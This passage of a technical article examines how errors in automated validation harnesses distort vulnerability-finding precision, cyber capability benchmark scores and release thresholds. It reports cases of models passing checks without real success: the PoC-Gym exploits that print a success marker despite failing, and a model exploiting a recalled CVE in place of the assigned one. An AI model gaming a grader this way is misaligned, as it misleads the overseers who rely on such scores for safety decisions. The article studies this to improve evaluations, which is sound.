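The share of rejected findings that are real depends on the finder's precision, so the first finder's 34% is far too high for the second. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can remain unbiased with reused labels if its weight is 1/J, but it then becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula and is just as unstable when J is small.

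Rogan–Gladen still fails if the new finder reports different types of flaw and the harness's error rates change as a result. Having experts review a new random sample of each finder's reports avoids both problems. If there is no time for this, the evaluator can use Rogan–Gladen with old labels, but should say so.

### Known vulnerable and patched pairs

Controls test the harness on cases whose answers are already known. A positive control is a published vulnerability with a working PoC, which the harness should confirm. A negative control is the same PoC run on the patched software, which the harness should reject. Controls quickly reveal a harness that confirms everything or nothing. If a harness confirms 30 out of 30 positive controls, its sensitivity to similar flaws is probably above 90%.

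Controls are less suitable for estimating error rates on new findings. Published flaws are probably easier to confirm than new ones, and patched builds differ from a model's typical false findings, which may come with a badly built test or a PoC that simulates the flaw. A harness could reject every patched build and still accept many of these false findings.

Some patched builds also retain the flaw, as the 2016 version of plexus-utils did. Ding and Wu judged that 217 of CyberGym's 1,507 "fixed" builds, or 14%, retained part or all of the original flaw. Most of these judgements come from reading the source code, so some may be wrong. If they are right and the flaws can still be triggered, a harness with a true specificity of 90% would score only about 80% on such controls, because it would correctly confirm many of the surviving flaws.

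A positive control can also support the rejection of a single finding by showing that the detection tool works on that build. Zhang and Chen describe a function that two human studies had labeled vulnerable. Their agent rejected the label after a leak detector found nothing, and a positive control showed that the detector could have reported a leak. They kept the case as a documented disagreement.

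### Hiding the verdict from reviewers

An expert who knows that the harness confirmed a finding may not look as hard for reasons to reject it. The evaluator should therefore mix confirmed and rejected findings in random order and remove the verdicts. Ding and Wu gave two reviewers the materials for each task but withheld the existing label and the language model's reasoning. They then re-examined any task where a review conflicted with the label. They would have missed mistakes that the reviewers shared with the language model.

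Blinding will often be incomplete for vulnerability findings, because an expert who runs the PoC sees whether the program crashes. Experts can reduce this problem by recording their opinion of the code before they run anything.

*One note in three* (2026) used a blind review to check reported errors in medical notes written by AI. A physician judged a mix of 21 reported errors that an automated panel had accepted and nine that it had rejected, and considered all nine rejected errors genuine. The panel may have been too strict, or the physician may have been too lenient. Adding a few items known to be false would help distinguish these explanations. The nine also came only from rejections that the panel had rated important, so the result can't be generalized to all rejections.

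The physician stopped after 30 of the 45 planned items, but this did not bias the sample because the items were in random order. Evaluators who may run out of expert time should likewise shuffle the findings within each group.

### Unresolved findings and expert mistakes

Findings that the harness leaves unresolved should form a third group with its own random sample. Experts also need a way to say that they can't decide. In the running example, the experts called 66 rejected findings false. Suppose they had been unsure about 10 of those. The share of rejected findings that are real would then be between 34% and 44%, and precision between 70% and 74%, before allowing for sampling error.

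How often experts agree depends on the task. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, two security PhD students agreed on all 50 findings when deciding whether each matched a known vulnerability. Judging is harder without a known answer to compare against. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 54 of 60 possible failures in AI-written security repairs, a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhang and Chen report a kappa of 0.55 between two human studies of the same functions in the BigVul dataset. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged possible mismatches between software and its specification, and kappa was only 0.13 on the 18 that all five felt able to decide.

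If experts make mistakes, the audit is also an imperfect reference standard. Suppose the experts in the running example correctly classify 95% of real findings and 95% of false ones. Estimated precision falls only from 70% to 68%, but the harness's estimated specificity falls from 90% to 82%. Specificity falls further because the experts wrongly reject 28 of the 560 real findings that the harness confirmed, which nearly doubles the harness's apparent false confirmations.

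Choi and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct for the experts' errors. Here it gives a precision of (0.68 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 70%. The evaluator must first measure the experts' error rates, for example by having a panel settle a subset of findings after longer investigation. More ordinary reviews would not reduce the uncertainty in those rates. If nobody has measured the rates, a single opinion on each finding can't determine the true precision, however many findings the experts review.

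### What a published accuracy figure should state

Fiedler proposes a reporting checklist for evaluations that language models grade. Adapted to vulnerability findings, it would require a published accuracy figure to state:

- the finder, the software it searched, the unit of counting and the definition of a real vulnerability
- whether the figure covers all findings, only confirmed ones or only those that experts reviewed
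- how many findings the harness confirmed, rejected and left unresolved
- how many findings from each group the experts reviewed, how the evaluator chose them and whether the experts knew the verdicts
- the harness's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and which findings the evaluator used to measure them
- the method of estimation, the interval and the sources of uncertainty it includes
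- how often the experts disagreed, and how far the figure would move if every unresolved case were real or every one false

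## What harness errors do to capability scores and thresholds

Developers and governments also use validation harnesses to measure what a model can do. A capability benchmark gives the model a fixed set of tasks, and the score is the share of tasks on which the harness confirms the result. The formula for apparent precision carries over. If t is the share of tasks the model really solves, then:

score = t × Se + (1 − t) × (1 − Sp)

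Here a real solution takes the place of a real finding, and a failed attempt takes the place of a false one.

### CyberGym's pass rule

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 software projects. In the main task, the model gets the pre-patch code and a short description of the flaw, and must write a PoC. It can test its attempts on the vulnerable build. The harness then runs the PoC under sanitizers on the vulnerable and patched builds, and the PoC passes if it crashes only the vulnerable one.

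CyberGym scores have risen quickly. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security vendor depthfirst, reports that Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model when the benchmark launched in 2025, scored 17.9%. Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%.

The pass rule has changed over that time. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) also counted a PoC as a success if it crashed the patched build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested then, reproduced 11.9% of the flaws and crashed the patched build on another 2.2% of tasks, so its score would be about 14% under the old rule and 12% under the new one. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a UK government rerun from May 2026, reports the two outcomes separately. GPT-4.1 scored 11.6% for reproduced flaws and 3.1% for PoCs that also affected the fixed version.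 Wang and colleagues had measured 9.4% reproduction for the same model, so a rerun can move a score by two points.

The rule rightly rejects a PoC that crashes both builds by triggering a different bug, but it also rejects one that triggers a part of the target flaw that the patch failed to fix. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 PoCs that crashed the patched build. By comparing these crashes with those from the original PoCs, they identified 18 incomplete patches and replaced the patched builds in those cases. More false rejections of this kind may remain, since Ding and Wu judged that 217 of the patched builds still contained some or all of the flaw.

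### A ceiling on scores

If the harness never passes a failed attempt, the score is t × Se, so it cannot exceed Se. If the harness has the same error rates for every model, the gap between two models' scores is their true gap multiplied by J.

| Harness (Se / Sp) | True rate 20% | True rate 80% | True rate 90% | True rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 / 1.00 | 20% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.92 / 1.00 | 18% | 74% | 83% | 92% |
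| 0.92 / 0.95 | 22% | 75% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.70 / 0.90 | 22% | 58% | 64% | 70% |

With the last harness, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. The ceiling also makes a model's improvement look smaller. A model that goes from solving 80% of tasks to 90% has halved its failures, but with the harness in the second row, its measured failures fall only from 26% to 17%, a drop of about a third.

depthfirst says that not every remaining failure on CyberGym reflects a lack of ability. It reports failures caused by constraints of the harness, mismatched sanitizer results or crash traces, PoCs that triggered a different bug, and descriptions that did not fit the patch or the reference answer. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may come from tuning to the benchmark. depthfirst sells security software and has built an internal evaluation of its own, and it gives no counts for these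 faults.

The claim is plausible, though, because a gap of five points is only 75 tasks. Wang and colleagues used a language model to remove tasks with uninformative descriptions, and a human check of 300 tasks found the filter 96% precise. If 4% of the tasks it kept have poor descriptions, that is about 60 tasks, or four points. Sampling error is only about 1.5 points either way for a score of 90%, so a confidence interval would not reveal the problem.

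### A reversed ranking

If the error rates are the same for every model and J is positive, the harness keeps models in the right order on average. The order can change if the error rates differ between models. For example, a harness that never passes a failed attempt can still rank model B below a weaker model A if it rejects more of B's real solutions. Model B might write larger inputs that run into a time limit, or tend to reach the flaw by a route that the patch left open.

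| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 85% |
| Sensitivity of the harness | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Score | 76% | 75% |
| Score corrected with model A's sensitivity | 80% | 79% |
| Score corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 80% | 85% |

Model B solves 6% more tasks than model A, but the harness is 8% more likely to confirm a solution from model A. The scores are close enough that an evaluator would probably call the models equal.

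Measuring the harness's error rates on model A and using them to correct both models' scores cannot correct a wrong ranking, because the correction subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same J. It widens the gaps between scores, including any gap that favors the worse model. If the shared rates don't fit a model, the error in its corrected score is the difference between its observed score and the score those rates would predict from its true score, divided by J.

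Fiedler found a large error of this kind on the biology questions discussed earlier. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of them correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B did. Two other language models acted as judges, and both were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
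| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with a shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected separately for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separately for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and dividing −12.7 by that gives −33. The 95% intervals for both shared corrections lay entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong winner. Separate corrections avoided that mistake, but their intervals were at least about 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

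Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero, but passing this check isn't enough to justify a shared correction. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6.

### A scorer that read the wrong database

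A fault in the software around a benchmark can do more damage than an imprecise check. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, ran 4,320 sessions of τ-bench, in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer by changing a database. To determine the correct final state, the benchmark's scorer resets the database and runs a reference solution, but it never undoes the solution's changes.

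Reading the verdict leaves the reference solution's result in the database. This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, which reads the verdict only once. Chen's software scored each session again after it had ended, so the scorer compared the reference solution with itself. When Chen later replayed every recorded action on a clean database, overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

If the replay is right, the faulty setup confirmed all 2,829 real successes and 1,244 of the 1,491 failures. Its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity 17% and its J 0.17. The share of failures that passed also differed between agents:

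| Agent | Recorded success | Success after replay | Failures that passed | Shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98% | 64% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 98% | 73% | 91% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96% | 72% | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 86% | 53% | 70% | 13% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, although its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful. The last column applies the correction formula using error rates pooled across all four agents. The agents are still in the wrong order, and the gap between the top and bottom rows is 75 points, when the true gap is about 12.

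A simple control would have exposed the fault. Chen constructed a session in which the agent changed nothing and said goodbye, and the faulty setup recorded the database as correct. Evaluators can run a do-nothing agent through any harness before they test a real agent. Chen also deliberately added faults to the scorer, and eight such checks caught 54 of 57 detectable cases. The three misses all came from a scorer that suppressed its internal errors. Chen could not apply the method to a second, independently built benchmark.

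### Repeated attempts

Many evaluations count a task as solved if any of several attempts passes, which can reveal ability that a single attempt would miss. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different agent programs, each program solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of CyberGym's tasks, but together they solved 18.4%. Extra attempts also reduce the effect of random false rejections. If a harness rejects 20% of real solutions by chance, it rejects five in a row only 0.03% of the time.

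False confirmations build up in the same way. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − 0.98^k. For 50 attempts this is 64%. A model that can solve 30% of the tasks would then score about 75%.

The figure depends on independence. If the harness accepts every wrong answer on 2% of the tasks and none on the others, more attempts change nothing. In an intermediate case, the check is weak on 10% of the tasks, where it passes a fifth of the failed attempts, and sound on the rest:

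| Attempts | Independent errors | Weak check on 10% of tasks | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 2% |

An evaluator who audits only single attempts would measure 2% in all three cases. To learn how the error rate grows, they have to audit the tasks that passed after many attempts.

### Selection towards what the harness accepts

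The table assumes that a model doesn't adapt its attempts to the harness. A model that learns why an attempt failed can revise it until it passes, so the chance of a false confirmation may rise with each try.

*PoC-Gym* shows the result of such a loop. Three models wrote exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software. After a failed check, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. In the simplest version, an exploit passed if it finished normally and printed a success marker. In one case, the exploit printed the marker even though its own test for success had failed. The researchers then traced each passing exploit to see whether it had reached the vulnerable code.

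| Model | Passed the check | Reached the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| GPT-5 | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The model with the most passes had the fewest real results. A stricter version also required the exploit to reach a particular line of code that an automated analysis had linked to the flaw. In that version, passes for gpt-oss-20b fell from 18 to 5, while its real results hardly changed, at 4. Across the 338 runs in both versions, 116 passed, and 65 of those (56%) reached the flaw. The share that exploited the flaw may be lower, since a program can run vulnerable code without exploiting it.

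Selection can also happen between models, as developers keep whatever raises the score. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes information about the scoring harness as an "overlooked lever" for improving an agent's CyberGym results. It is fine to tell an agent which kind of crash counts, but a comparison between an agent that has this information and one that lacks it partly measures the difference in their instructions.

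OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives an example from biology. OpenAI had scored models' DNA designs with software that predicts how strongly a protein will bind to them. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because it expects better designs to become harder to distinguish from ones that mimic the predictor's mistakes.

### Graded checks

CyberGym treats a crash as the end of the task, although an attacker usually needs much more. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and divides the attacker's work into 16 steps that a harness can check separately. The lowest steps are running the patched code and causing a crash. Higher steps include reading and writing any part of the program's memory, and the highest is running the attacker's own code.

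The steps separate models that would score similarly on a crash test. The publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested reached the vulnerable code on nearly every bug and often caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, and only on one bug. Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, did so on 18 of the 41 bugs.

Lee and Brumley avoid language models as judges and use random challenges for the higher steps. To test whether an exploit can read any part of memory, the harness stores a random 64-bit number, gives the exploit its address and compares the answer with the number. It sends the result through a separate channel, so printing the expected output does not help. A blind guess would succeed about once in 18 quintillion attempts. The model can therefore call the grader without limit and keep all the credit it earns, with little risk that a guess will pass.

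The lower steps have less protection. One requires the vulnerable and fixed builds to end differently on the same input. If a program crashed at random in 1% of runs on either build, one call to the grader would show a difference about 2% of the time. Over fifty calls, the chance of at least one such difference would be 64%.

Even an exact check may not establish what the evaluator wants to know. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a task earned full credit if any of five attempts ran the attacker's code. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but could not exploit it, so it used a different vulnerability it recalled, CVE-2024-0517. The harness correctly recorded that the attack worked, and the result is valid evidence that Astra can exploit V8, but counting it as an exploit of the vulnerability in the task would be a false confirmation.

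OpenAI suspects that such memories inflated the score. It built a second test from 20 V8 vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that test, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The system card also describes a fault in the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 vulnerabilities in two JavaScript engines. The grader is meant to check whether a PoC's crash originates in the right source files, but OpenAI found that it was not accurate enough, which created an "error ceiling". OpenAI had used that grader for GPT-5.6 Sol's system card. For Astra, OpenAI added an agent that investigates the cause of each crash and checks whether repairing the target files stops the PoC. The new grader may well be more accurate, but it needs its own audit because it depends on a model's judgement.

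### Dropping disputed items

Some evaluators remove tasks whose correct answer is in doubt. AWS's *The state of AI for security* presents the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. Several reviewers examine each label independently. If they still disagree, AWS moves the sample to an unscored pool rather than correcting the label. It repeats the process until reviewers contest fewer than 3% of the scored samples.

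Of the 14,822 samples, 5,127 are unscored. AWS also keeps unscored samples in the benchmark to make it harder to tune a system to the test, so we can't tell from this number how many were disputed. A human review of 100 randomly chosen scored samples found no wrong labels, so their error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

Careful checking is particularly important here because, when building the benchmark, AWS discarded samples that leading models classified easily. A model that classifies the code correctly will appear to fail when the label is wrong, so this filtering tends to keep mislabelled samples.

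Dropping disputed tasks keeps their wrong labels out of the score, but the score then estimates accuracy on only the clear tasks. Suppose 10% of the tasks are disputed. Model A is right on 90% of the clear tasks and 60% of the disputed ones, or 87.0% overall. Model B is right on 88% and 85%, or 87.7% overall. If the evaluator drops the disputed tasks, model A leads by two points, although model B is slightly better overall. The evaluator could instead keep the disputed tasks and publish a range. Model A's score would be between 81%, if it were wrong on all the disputed tasks, and 91%, if it were right on all of them.

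Benchmark builders also drop tasks they cannot score properly. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to CyberGym in which models must also repair the flaw without breaking the program. Experts rejected 26% of the tasks that reached the final review, for instance because the software's own tests failed or did not cover the vulnerable code well enough. Those tasks could have produced unreliable verdicts, but removing them means the benchmark over-represents projects with good tests, where repairs may be easier.

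Vals AI reran *CyberBench* (2026), which tests similar skills, with a stricter grader and kept only the 56 repair tasks it could grade reliably. It warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

### Decisions at a threshold

Harness errors matter most when a score helps decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. False rejections can hide a dangerous capability, and false confirmations can make a developer believe in one that does not exist.

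Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can solve at least half of a set of attack tasks. A model that solves 60% scores only 48% if the harness confirms 80% of real solutions, so the company releases it without the safeguards. Another model solves 40%, and the harness confirms all of those solutions but, over many attempts, also passes a fifth of the tasks the model failed to solve. That model scores 52%, so the company restricts it unnecessarily.

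If the error rates are known, the company can convert the threshold itself:

score threshold = true threshold × Se + (1 − true threshold) × (1 − Sp)

For the harness with a sensitivity of 0.80 and no false confirmations, a threshold set at a true score of 50% corresponds to a measured score of 40%. If the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80, a cautious company would assume 0.60 and act at a measured score of 30%.

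How cautious the company should be depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let M be the loss from missing a dangerous capability and F the loss from a false alarm. Adding safeguards has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards when that probability exceeds 10%.

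False alarms do cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. The company also limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and warned that safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Defenders would have lost time for nothing if the model had not been dangerous, but missing a real danger could have let attackers use the model with weaker protections.

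A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. While still testing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level and began to respond before it had a firm answer. That fits a rule of acting on a fairly low probability that a model is at this level.

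OpenAI based its final decision on both automatically scored benchmarks and expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A few successes may be enough to show that a model has a capability, and experts can check each one by hand. It is harder to show that a model lacks the capability, because any of the rejected attempts could have been a real success.

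Suppose a harness records that a model failed all 50 attempts at a task. If the harness never rejects a real success, the model's true success rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. If the harness confirms only half of real successes, that limit doubles to about 12%. An evaluator who wants to declare a model safe therefore needs to audit the rejections and measure the harness's sensitivity. MOSAIC-Bench audited the confirmations, which does not measure sensitivity.

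The way refusals are scored can also determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. OpenAI treats a score of 80% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge as a sign that a model may be dangerous. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that refuses may still be able to answer, and someone may find a way around the refusal.

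Vals AI counts refusals as failures. On its leaderboard, Astra scored 41% and ranked 45th of 48, far below OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at 78%. Refusals are a likely explanation, given Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. An entry called Daybreak Blue, also the name of OpenAI's programme for giving defenders fuller access, scored 73%. Vals AI's method suits customers who want to know what a model will do for them. A company that relied on the 41% to assess how dangerous Astra is could badly underestimate it.

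### When a narrow check is accurate enough

One reply to these concerns is that evaluators can choose tasks with checks so exact that harness errors hardly matter. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce known flaws partly because running the PoC reliably shows whether a model succeeded. Random challenges like those in ExploitBench, and the secret tokens described earlier, make the chance of a false confirmation by guesswork negligible. Language models are much less reliable as judges. AWS tested 12 models on the Deception Benchmark, using samples it had selected to be hard for models, and none had a J above 0.6.

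The reply is convincing for large differences. If false confirmations on CyberGym are rare, a system's score above 90% means the harness confirmed at least 90% of its real solutions. If the harness was about as sensitive for Claude Sonnet 4, that model's true success rate was at most about 20%, against a measured 17.9%. Harness error could not plausibly explain the rise to 83.1%, although some of it may come from agents better adapted to the benchmark.

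It is less convincing for small differences, because a check can detect crashes without error and still reject correct PoCs. Sensitivity may also vary between models, which a single calibration will not reveal. High-scoring systems, however, have few rejections to examine. A system that scores 90% on CyberGym fails about 151 tasks, and one that scores 95% fails about 75. Experts could review all of these roughly 226 rejected attempts to find out how much of the five-point gap comes from the harness.
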